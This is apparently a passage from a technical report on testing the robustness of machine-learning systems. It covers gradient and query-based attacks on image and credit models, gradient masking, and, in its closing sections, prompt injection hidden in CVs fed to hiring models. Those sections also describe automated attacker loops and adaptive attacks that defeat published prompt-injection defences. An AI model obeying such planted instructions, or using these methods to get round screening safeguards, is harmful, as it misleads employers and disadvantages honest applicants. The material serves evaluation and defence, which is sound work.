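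Smart-card evaluators reduce this problem by scoring the first successful attack and its repetition separately (O'Donoghue, 2026, *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*). For the glasses, the first intruder's attack would score high and the next intruder's would score low. O'Donoghue, who chairs an expert group on attacks at an industry body for secure chips, also lists AI agents as a new topic in rating how long an attack takes. If an agent can do an expert's work overnight, the scores for time and expertise both fall, and old ratings will overstate a product's security.

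### Adapting the table to deep learning

A proposed standard, ISO/IEC 25959, would adapt the table to image recognition systems that use deep learning. The proposal, published by Britain's standards body, BSI, as *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, gives two reasons: the general table contains nothing specific to attacks on deep learning, and its four levels do not match the three in the EU's Cybersecurity Act (basic, substantial and high).

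The proposal is also meant to reduce how much evaluators have to read. They must search public sources for known attacks, and about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 had "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. A suitable table would let a laboratory skip papers whose attacks need more effort than the product has to withstand. It would express the five factors in terms researchers already use, such as hours of GPU time, the minimum number of queries, and how noticeable the altered input is. Measuring noticeability would help in the case of the guard at the gate.

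The proposal illustrates each level with an example:

| Assurance | Example | Attacks to concentrate on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Personal use with no security role | Black-box attacks that need little knowledge and no training of models |
| Substantial | Automated checkout | Physical attacks shown to work in the real world, such as a patch that makes an expensive item register as a cheap one |
| High | Object detection for self-driving vehicles | White-box attacks with full knowledge of the model, its training data and its defences |

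These examples are a sensible start, but they mix what the attacker knows ("black-box" and "white-box") with how the attack reaches the camera ("physical"). A shopper can print a patch from the internet without knowing how it was made. An evaluator who excluded that patch from basic-level testing because its inventor had to train a model would miss one of the easiest attacks to repeat.

White-box attacks do not always deserve a high score. The general table gives points for how hard the information is to get, so full knowledge of a model that anyone can download earns no points. Researchers have already had to improvise. For example, *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) bases its knowledge score on whether an attack is white-, grey- or black-box, and leaves out elapsed time.

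The new table must still go through a committee draft, a draft for wider comment and a formal approval stage before publication. The project began on 18 September 2025, and the working draft reached stage 20.60, the end of its comment period, on 25 February 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute (ISS's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*). ISO's page still showed that stage in mid-2026. The project covers only image recognition. Other fields may borrow the table, but a credit-scoring company would have to adapt it again.

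### The dispute over white-box testing

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. Only 4.1% of their respondents gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box evasion attack needs, while 34.6% gave outsiders access to the inputs, with or without the model. NIST's taxonomy likewise calls black-box attacks "the most practical" and justifies white-box ones as a test against the worst case. A provider that defends against attacks that never occur may lower its system's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

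However, the survey counted only access that companies knew they had given. It could not count leaks or attackers who work on a substitute model. Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network also fooled another. Nearly half the respondents (48.1%) said they took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data. An attacker who guesses which public model a product started from may already have a close copy.

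Carlini and colleagues defend white-box testing with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works. They allow a defender to keep something secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, but a model's parameters do badly on both because retraining is slow and attackers can copy a model's behaviour from its answers. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, about 35% of respondents allowed outsiders the access to queries and outputs that such copying usually requires.

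Carlini and colleagues also argue that resistance to white-box attacks implies resistance to black-box ones, but this is true only if the white-box test is a good one. Some defences scramble the gradients, the signals inside a model that many white-box attacks follow, so these attacks fail while a simple black-box attack still succeeds. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* also warns that people have often applied white-box attacks incorrectly. A black-box test is an easy way to check for both problems. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) lists twelve attack techniques that need full knowledge and seven that need none.

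A provider that owns its model has a strong case for white-box testing, because it already has full access. Testing what a realistic attacker could do still helps in judging how serious the results are. The gate's provider could design one pair of glasses using the real model and another using a substitute, then compare how often each pair opens the gate. If the first pair works in 60% of attempts and the second in 2%, most of the gate's resistance to this attack depends on keeping the model secret, and the provider would have to explain why it expects the model to stay secret.

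## Generating adversarial inputs for image and tabular models

Once the threat model fixes what an attacker may change, finding an attack becomes a search. The tester looks for the permitted change that increases the model's error the most. Write *x* for the original input, *y* for the correct answer and *A(x)* for the permitted versions of *x*, as before. Let *L* be the loss, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The task is then:

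find the *x′* in *A(x)* that makes *L(f(x′), y)* as large as possible

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to make the loss small. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to make the loss large, so a tester can reuse much of the training software.

A search for adversarial inputs tries only some of the permitted inputs, so it can miss one that makes the model fail. The accuracy a tester measures under attack is therefore never lower than the true figure and is often higher, especially when the attack is weak.

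### A linear example

Imagine a lender that scores risk from three features: the share of the card limit in use, whether the applicant owns a home (1 for yes) and whether there is a default on file (1 for yes). The weights are 2, −1 and 3. The model adds up the weighted features, subtracts 0.5 and refuses anyone who scores above zero. An applicant with a fully used card, a home and no default has the input (1, 1, 0):

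2 × 1 − 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the lender refuses.

Suppose an attacker may move each feature by 0.1. The best choice is to move each one against the sign of its weight, which gives (0.9, 1.1, −0.1):

2 × 0.9 − 1 × 1.1 + 3 × (−0.1) − 0.5 = −0.1, so the lender approves.

No real applicant could make two of those changes, since nobody has fewer than zero defaults. But the same arithmetic applies to any linear model. The score fell by 0.6, which is 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights (2 + 1 + 3).

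In general, if there are *n* features, the average weight has size *m* and each feature may move by *ε*, the attacker can shift the score by *ε* × *m* × *n*. The total shift grows with *n* even though the limit on each feature stays the same. For an image with 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and a limit of 0.03 per pixel, the attacker can shift the score by 3. Random noise of the same strength pushes some pixels the right way and others the wrong way, so most of it cancels out. Its typical effect grows only with the square root of *n* and is 0.03 in this example, a hundred times smaller. This is one reason networks that withstand noise can still fail under attack.

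*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested the argument on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel was shifted by 0.25 in whichever direction increased the model's loss. People can still read the altered digits easily.

### Following the gradient

A neural network has no single set of weights to read off, but it does have a gradient, written ∇ₓ*L*. For each feature, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises if that feature increases slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, treats the gradient as if it were the weights of a linear model:

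*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L(f(x), y)*)

Every feature moves by the full *ε*, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. The method needs one gradient calculation per input, which takes a fraction of a second. It finds the worst possible change exactly for logistic regression but only approximates it for a neural network, because the network's gradient changes as the input moves.

The paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this: original images and their FGSM versions lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear along the attack's direction than along a random one. This weakens the explanation, but FGSM still works often enough to be useful. The finding also suggests that an attacker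 who recalculates the gradient along the way should do better than one who takes a single step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test for image classifiers. With a limit of *ε* on each pixel, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within *ε* of the original image.
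2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step *α* in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the permitted set. Any pixel that has strayed more than *ε* from its original value returns to the limit, and any value outside the valid range returns to the edge of that range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from other random points, and count the attack as successful if any run fools the model.

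Steps 2 to 4 in one line, with Π for the projection:

*xₜ₊₁* = Π(*xₜ* + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L(f(xₜ), y)*))

If a pixel starts at 0.50 and *ε* is 0.03, for example, a step that would take it to 0.54 leaves it at 0.53.

The number of steps has a large effect on the result. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then tested it with attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The network classified 87.3% of the unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. If a provider had set its threshold at 50%, the model would have passed under FGSM and failed under PGD with 20 steps.

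Restarting an attack from different points can also make it stronger. On a network for handwritten digits, accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps from one starting point and 90.4% after 40 steps from each of 20. Extra restarts eventually stop helping. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on single images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

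### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change in advance and make the error as large as possible. The Carlini-Wagner attack puts the size of the change into the quantity it minimises. In the form that ETSI gives in its 2024 report on security testing, it looks for the *x′* that minimises

‖*x′* − *x*‖ + *c* · *g(x′)*

The first term is the distance from the original. The function *g* is zero or less when the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and positive otherwise. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. The search changes the input too little to fool the model when *c* is too small, and changes it more than necessary when *c* is too large.

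The attack has no upper limit on how much it can change the input, so it should always succeed, and the useful result is the size of the change it needed. ETSI rates the quality of its examples as very high and its computational efficiency as low, and gives FGSM the opposite ratings. It makes sense to use FGSM for quick checks during development and the slower attacks for the evidence that goes in the file.

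### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

Poorly chosen PGD settings make the model look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two common causes of PGD failure.

One problem with projected gradient descent (PGD) is its fixed step size. Auto-PGD adjusts the step size automatically, so the tester chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps of 2*ε* and reviews progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far.

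The other cause is the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a model is almost completely certain of the right answer, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction in which to change the input. A developer can cause this by accident. Multiplying all of a model's raw output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it makes the model look more certain and reduces the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein therefore designed a second loss that divides the gap between the top scores by another gap between scores, so that the constant cancels out.

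AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of these two losses, then FAB, a gradient attack that searches for the smallest successful change, and then Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It uses the same settings for every model. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

The table shows why one attack is not enough. It gives Croce and Hein's figures for the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that four defended models still classified correctly under each attack.

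| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Developers' own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, by Mądry's team | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Defence A | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Defence B | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Defence C | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |

A tester who used only the first attack would have ranked Defence A far above the other three, even though it had no resistance at all. FAB changed none of Defence B's correct classifications, while random search changed most of them.

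AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 models from published papers, and came within 0.03 percentage points of the reported figure for the other. The difference was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. These developers were research teams that had every reason to expect others to check their results. A provider testing its own product in private has less reason to expect this, so it should fix the settings in advance or use a method that has none. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a good score on it should be interpreted that way.

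### Attacks that use only the model's answers

An attacker without access to the model's internals cannot calculate a gradient, but can estimate one by asking questions. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, added a random pattern *u* to the image, asked the model for its output, subtracted the same pattern and asked again. If the probability of the wanted answer, *P*, is higher with the pattern added than with it subtracted, the image should move a little towards the pattern. Averaging over *n* random patterns of strength *σ* gives an estimate of the gradient:

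(1 / 2*nσ*) · Σ [*P(x + σuᵢ)* − *P(x − σuᵢ)*] · *uᵢ*

The attacker then runs PGD with the estimate in place of the real gradient. If the model returns only a label, the attacker must first build a substitute for the missing probability by adding noise to the image many times and counting how often the model still returns the target label, which takes far more queries.

Ilyas and colleagues attacked a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tried to make it give a particular wrong answer chosen at random. The last column uses the price they quote for a commercial image service, $2.40 per thousand queries.

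| What the model reveals | Success rate | Median queries | Cost of the median attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 | about $28 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | about $119 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | about $6,500 |

When the probabilities were hidden, the attack needed more than 200 times as many queries, so hiding them is a defence against attackers who pay for queries or would be noticed sending so many. Better methods have since reduced the number of queries needed. The task is also easier than the one in the table if the attacker will accept any wrong answer.

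Another way to attack a model using only its output labels is to move along the boundary between two answers. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts with a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong. It tries small random steps back towards the original and keeps only those that leave the answer wrong. The image ends up close to the original, just on the wrong side of the boundary. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) replaces most of the random steps with an estimate, made in each round, of which way the boundary faces. It steps in that direction, then returns to the boundary by repeatedly halving the remaining distance.

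*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses plain random search. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each changed by the maximum amount allowed. The attack then picks a square at random, shifts the colours inside it to the limit and queries the model for its scores, keeping the change only if the correct answer's lead has shrunk. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. On ImageNet models, the method needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack of its kind. These measurements support the text of ETSI's report, which calls the attack's query efficiency high, although the report's overview table rates it as low.

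Square Attack's simplicity also makes it useful in testing. It uses no information about the model's internals, yet it lowered the accuracy of the digit classifier from Mądry's team to 88.56%. The strongest of AutoAttack's three gradient attacks, which have full access to the model, lowered it only to 90.57%.

*Transfer from a substitute model* needs no queries to the target until the final attempt. The attacker trains or downloads a similar model, attacks it with PGD, and submits the results to the real one. How well this works depends heavily on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues tried it on their CIFAR-10 network with 7-step PGD:

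- Images computed on the network itself left an accuracy of 50.0%.
- Images computed on a separately trained copy, which had gone through the same adversarial training, left 64.2%.
- Images computed on a copy with ordinary training left 86.0%, barely below the 87.3% on clean images.

A tester who had only the last copy might have concluded that the network was nearly immune. The figures are also a reason not to rely on a stored collection of adversarial examples, although ETSI considers this justifiable because attacks transfer. A collection makes it easy to check that a new version has not lost an old defence, but it is poor evidence of resistance to an attacker who works on the current version. ETSI also warns testers to check that the system has not been built to recognise the test examples.

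Query counts from image research probably overstate the effort needed to attack a credit model. An attacker who adjusts tens of thousands of pixels has to learn something about each of them, but a loan applicant controls perhaps five fields. If a lender refuses an application with a stated income of €30,000 and approves the same one at €60,000, an attacker can locate the threshold to within €30 using ten more queries, each of which halves the gap.

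### Credit records and other tables

Besides the fields that an applicant cannot alter at all, records in a table have fields that do not move freely within a limit, as pixels do:

- Some take only certain values. A loan has one purpose from a list, and an applicant has a whole number of children.
- Some can move in one direction only, such as the length of a credit history.
- Some depend on others. Someone who earns €40,000 and pays €12,000 a year on debts has a debt-to-income ratio of 30%. If the stated income rises to €50,000, the ratio has to fall to 24%, and a record that still shows 30% contradicts itself.

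This matters for the imaginary lender from the start of this section, because the applicant's home ownership and clean record are facts on file, and only card use can change.

| What the attacker may change | Best input | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature, by up to 0.1 | (0.9, 1.1, −0.1) | −0.1 | Approve |
| Card use only, by up to 0.1 | (0.9, 1, 0) | 0.3 | Refuse |
| Card use only, by any amount | (0.74, 1, 0) | −0.02 | Approve |

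The first test finds an attack that nobody could carry out. The second excludes such attacks but keeps the small limit on changes customary in image research, so it misses an attack open to anyone who can move a quarter of a card balance elsewhere for a week. Only the third covers the changes an applicant could really make.

A tester can adapt PGD to tabular data. At each step, the software sets the gradient to zero for the fixed fields, changes the others, rounds each value to one that the form accepts, and recalculates any fields that depend on the changed ones. It then has to run the finished record through the model again, because rounding can undo a successful attack. A record that breaks a rule does not count, however wrong the model's output is.

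PGD doesn't work on the decision-tree models that many lenders use, because a tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Random search and boundary attacks still work. If applicants control only a few fields, the tester can often try every combination of values. For example, fourteen loan purposes, twenty income levels and ten card balances make 2,800 combinations, which a computer can score in seconds. If none of them turns a refusal into an approval, that result holds for those 2,800 records regardless of the attacker's skill.

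Researchers have tested attacks on real credit data less often than on images. Niewzwaag and colleagues did so in their Lending Club experiments, where the attacks could alter both income and the debt-to-income ratio. Anyone repeating the test should make sure the two values stay consistent, since a lender's software could reject an inconsistent record before the model scored it.

### Masked gradients

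Defence A in the AutoAttack table resisted a gradient attack almost perfectly but had no real robustness. Researchers call this gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradient gives no useful direction for finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the 2018 study by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, described three ways a defence can cause gradient masking and a way around each.

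| Cause | Typical defence | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient does not exist or is wrong | A filter cleans the image with an operation that has no usable derivative | Apply the filter as normal, but calculate the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged |
| The gradient is random | The system resizes or shifts each image at random before classifying it | Average the gradient over many random draws |
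| The gradient vanishes or explodes | The image passes through many rounds of processing | Restate the search in variables that avoid the loop |

The first of these tricks works because a good cleaning filter returns an image very similar to its input. The gradient is therefore only slightly wrong, and following it for many steps still leads to an adversarial example.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' designers had claimed white-box robustness but had not proved it mathematically. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The attacks stayed within the limits each defence's designers had set, and reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven and to 55% for the other. The adversarial training defence from Mądry's team, one of the two that did not rely on masked gradients,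 kept 47% accuracy.

Attacks like these are adaptive, meaning someone designed them with knowledge of the particular defence. Most of the defences were new, so no fixed list of attacks could have included them. This is the main reason a provider that adds an unusual defence cannot rely on standard software alone to test it.

The study also listed five warning signs that a test has run into masking:

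- A one-step attack such as FGSM does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some inputs, although it could turn any image into plain grey.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger limit does not raise the success rate.

A search that works properly cannot produce any of these signs, so each one points to a fault in the test. Defence A clearly shows the second sign, since Square Attack left 35.8% and the cross-entropy attack left 89.5%. These checks take little effort, and a report on any gradient-based test should include them.

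Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observed that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, and argued that some cases of gradient masking show none of them. The original study had made the same point more cautiously.

### Image classifiers since then

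Researchers can compare defended models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that held more than 120 of them by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack, so a model cannot keep a high rank by resisting AutoAttack alone.

Scores have risen slowly. The best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's main comparison kept 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2020. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists ten models from the leaderboard, and the best two keep about 71%, though other entries may be higher. A leading model for sorting small photographs into ten classes still gets more than a quarter of them wrong when someone alters them in ways that are hard to see.

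Gradient masking has continued since the failures of 2018, so the field's inexperience alone does not explain them. Talluri's review includes a 2025 study which found that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings. In another study from the same year, defences that clean images with a diffusion model (the technology behind many image generators) collapsed once the attackers calculated the gradients correctly. A third team built an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

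Adaptive attacks used to need an expert, which made them slow and expensive, but AI agents may change this. A 2025 benchmark that Talluri summarises tested whether language-model agents could break published defences by themselves. The agent that did best on the simplified exercises solved 75% of them but only 13% of the cases that used the researchers' real code. A different model solved 54% and 21% respectively. Agents have improved a good deal since, so these figures probably understate what a provider or an attacker could do with one today.

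### Automated test suites

Few testers write these attacks from scratch. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes one of the first collections, in which FGSM is a single command with *ε* as a setting. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox offers a much broader set of attacks and defences, and Microsoft's Counterfit is aimed at security assessments. These tools make attacks easy to run, but testers still have to choose the attacks and settings, and most of the errors described above came from those choices.

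Newer suites automate the choice of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* replaces AutoAttack's fixed set with a program that builds its own combination from similar components, designed to reach a high success rate in few steps. Talluri's Auto-ART (2026) has more than 50 attacks, including poisoning and model theft, and adds a screening stage before the attacks that need more computation.

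The screening produces two numbers. The first, RDI, is calculated without attacking the model. It compares the distance between classes inside the network with the spread within each class, on the theory that well-separated classes are harder to confuse. RDI ranked the ten RobustBench models in a similar order to AutoAttack (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be identical). It took about 12 seconds per model, compared with 360 for AutoAttack, although another table in the paper gives AutoAttack between 1,080 and 5,420 seconds.

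That would be useful for deciding which of several candidate models to test first, but it is weak support for anything more. Talluri tuned the RDI bands on the same ten models, and he points out that a correct order does not show whether the values themselves mean anything. A provider has to show that a particular model is good enough, which a comparison with other models does not establish.

The second number, the average size of the gradient, is meant to detect masked gradients. The software raises a flag when it is above 0.1. This seems backwards for the most common fault, vanished gradients, which would give a score close to zero. One of the two models that the software flagged also appears in Croce and Hein's results, with the same accuracy of 43.21% under AutoAttack. The flag looks like a false alarm, because gradient attacks did clearly better than Square Attack in those results, as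 they should on a model with healthy gradients. Combined with two other signals, the method detected 92% of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, but Talluri had chosen the threshold to reach that rate.

Auto-ART's most useful result is that measured robustness depends on the choice of norm. Developers had trained all ten models against small changes to every pixel, the L-infinity limit. When the suite also attacked them under other limits, such as a cap on the sum of all the changes, average accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower than under L-infinity alone, and accuracy under the worst limit was 23.5 points lower. (The paper's abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst, but that gap was 11.2.) The exact sizes of these drops depend on how much change each limit allowed, and there is no natural way to match limits across norms. But one would expect lower accuracy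 under the other limits from models trained against only one kind of attack.

The suite also produces a report that links its results to Article 15 of the AI Act, among other rules. All of its published measurements on classifiers come from CIFAR-10. A lender could use the attacks, but it would have to write the rules for its own records and check the screening thresholds on its own models before the report was of much use.

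## Generating attacks on language models and AI agents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount, as they can the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a reference, while adding a whole paragraph may change nothing that matters. Limiting the distance between the original and altered text is therefore of little use. The threat model has to state which text the attacker controls, how long it may be and whether the attack must go unnoticed by a human reader.

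The attack may also be an ordinary sentence. Suppose a company screens job applicants with a language model. Its software sends the model the job requirements, a shortlisting rule and the text of a CV, and the model returns a grade. All three parts reach the model as text, so a sentence in the CV that looks like an instruction from the recruiter may affect the grade as if the recruiter had written it. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in a document.

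A tester can often recognise a wrong answer here without knowing the right one. An instruction to the model is not evidence of an applicant's skills, so adding it should not change the grade.

### What applicants hide in their CVs

Some applicants already try this. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found hidden text in about 1% of them. Some applicants had used white type on a white page, for example, or one-point type. One of the study's two detectors compared an image of each page, as a person would see it, with the text that a computer extracts from the file.

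More than 90% of the hidden passages listed extra skills or described invented experience, and contained no instructions. Zhang and colleagues count these as prompt injection, but they are closer to the false income on a loan application, because they give the model false evidence without changing its task. A provider that tested only hidden instructions would miss most of what applicants hide. The 1% figure also excludes visible sentences addressed to the model, which the detectors did not look for.

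### Attacks on hiring models

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, measured how well such tricks work. They matched real LinkedIn profiles with real job advertisements and asked nine language models, some at more than one setting, to grade each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They added one of four kinds of text to the profile: an instruction to give a high grade, keywords from the advertisement, an invented job that fitted the advertisement, or a false notice that the employer had relaxed the requirements. They put each kind in four places, making 16 attacks.

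The table shows the percentage of candidates whose grade rose, averaged over the four places. The second figure in each cell is the result after the researchers added a sentence telling the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat.

| Model | Instruction | Keywords | Invented job | False requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6 → 1.1 | 6.6 → 0.3 | 40.0 → 1.3 | 97.5 → 44.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0 → 24.9 | 13.5 → 7.7 | 28.9 → 13.7 | 33.0 → 25.8 |
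| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1 → 4.2 | 8.3 → 6.7 | 19.2 → 6.1 | 50.8 → 20.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6 → 11.7 | 9.1 → 7.6 | 16.6 → 1.5 | 38.1 → 32.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3 → 22.5 | 93.7 → 27.5 | 97.1 → 22.5 | 95.9 → 56.1 |

A tester who tried only direct instructions on GPT-4o mini would have reported a 12.6% success rate and missed an attack that worked on almost everyone. The last two rows are for the same model, set to do different amounts of reasoning before it answers. A provider that tests at the high setting but sells the product at the minimal one to save money has not tested the configuration its customers use.

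These models are now old, and the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The models ran at their default settings, under which the same CV can get different grades on different runs, so some of the rises may be due to chance. The paper also gives its sample as 150 job-candidate pairs in one place, but refers to 150 jobs and 463 pairs in other results.

The correct grades are also uncertain. Three people with hiring experience graded 61 of the pairs and all agreed on only 20, of which 19 were clear rejections. The models rejected 94.7% of those 19 without an attack, but under attack they upgraded 42.2% on average. Nineteen pairs is a small sample, but these are the cases where an upgrade is most obviously a mistake.

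The defences also hurt honest candidates. The extra sentence about cheating cut the share of unaltered profiles graded as a match from 46.2% to 33.7%. Mu and colleagues also trained a model to point out instructions that did not belong in the text it was reading. Training and the extra sentence together lowered the average attack success rate by 26 percentage points, but only 26.8% of unaltered profiles still matched. About four in ten of the honest candidates who would have matched without the defences no longer did. A test report should give this figure next to the attack results.

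More recent models can still be easy to fool. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) hid instructions at the top, middle or end of CVs. They tried several ways of marking the applicant's text as untrusted, including warning the model, putting markers at the start and end of the CV, and replacing every space with a special character so that the model could tell which words came from the applicant. They report that such measures could reduce compliance with the hidden instructions from about 96% to below 6%. The warning alone stopped every attack on GPT-OSS-120B, but Nemotron-3-Ultra followed the hidden instructions even when the special character separated every word.

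In all 93 cases where an attack reversed a decision, Roy and colleagues also found a new fault in the model's stated reasons, whether the attack came from a CV or from a user of the system. For example, the model might record a missing qualification as present. Such faults are partly inevitable, since no true reason would support the new decision. But a recruiter who reads only the explanation may see a convincing case for the wrong candidate.

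Many screening tools rank applicants against one another, so the benefit of cheating depends on how many others cheat. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten equally experienced candidates. With GPT-4o mini, adding a sentence of praise to a single CV moved it up 0.6 places, and adding an instruction moved it up 2.4. With DeepSeek-V3.2, adding one sentence moved the CV up about four places on average, but the advantage shrank as more CVs contained the sentence and had almost disappeared once eight of the ten did. Testers should therefore alter one CV at a time, because altering all of them would make the system look robust. Altering one is also more realistic if only about 1% of real CVs contain hidden text.

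### How software searches for attack text

The researchers in these hiring studies wrote their attacks in advance and did not revise them when they failed. Automated attackers do revise, in a loop that would look like this for the CV screener:

1. Proposal: the software writes a passage and inserts it into a weak CV.
2. Response: the screening system grades the CV.
3. Score: the software measures how close the response came to the attacker's goal.
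4. Revision: the software keeps the most promising passages, changes them and starts again.

As with image classifiers, the search works much better if the system reveals a detailed score. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, one model lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the candidate every time. An attacker who saw only the shortlist would have learned nothing from that change. The provider's own testers should therefore use the scores even if applicants never see them.

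The main methods differ in how they produce the next proposal. Token search guided by gradients needs access to the model's internals. A token cannot be changed slightly, but the model represents each one as a list of numbers, so software can calculate which replacements would probably make the answer the attacker wants more likely. It tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best and repeats. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best-known version takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a passage of only 20 tokens. The result is often gibberish, which a recruiter would notice unless the applicant hid it. Nasr and colleagues consider these methods still unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text.

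One such method uses a second language model as the attacker. It reads the target's response, identifies why the attempt failed and rewrites the passage. OpenAI researchers found that revising after each response succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts and keeping the best, particularly when the attacker could make many queries (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*).

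Evolutionary search keeps a pool of passages. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a program gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a selection of earlier attempts, including the best ones, along with their results. Gemini wrote eight new passages per round. The program stored the best passages separately by length and diversity, so that one early success did not crowd out other ideas.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. After each batch of attempts, training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of text that scored well. This takes more computation at the start, but the trained attacker can use what it has learned against the next target.

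All of these methods can exploit a badly designed score. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacker had to make a model output a certain phrase. The attacker found that repeating a string many times raised the score, because language models tend to echo repeated text, but this did not test the defence. The researchers therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

Testers can use existing services instead of building the loop themselves. *GreyZone* (2026) describes several that generate and run attacks, including Promptfoo, PyRIT and DeepTeam. Some send single messages, while others adapt their attacks to earlier responses. A provider that buys such a service should check which kind it is getting, because the difference can be very large.

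### Defences before and after the attacker adapts

Nasr and colleagues measured that difference on 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules. The originally reported attack success rates were close to zero for most of the defences. For each defence, the researchers chose the adaptive attack they thought most likely to beat it.

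| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
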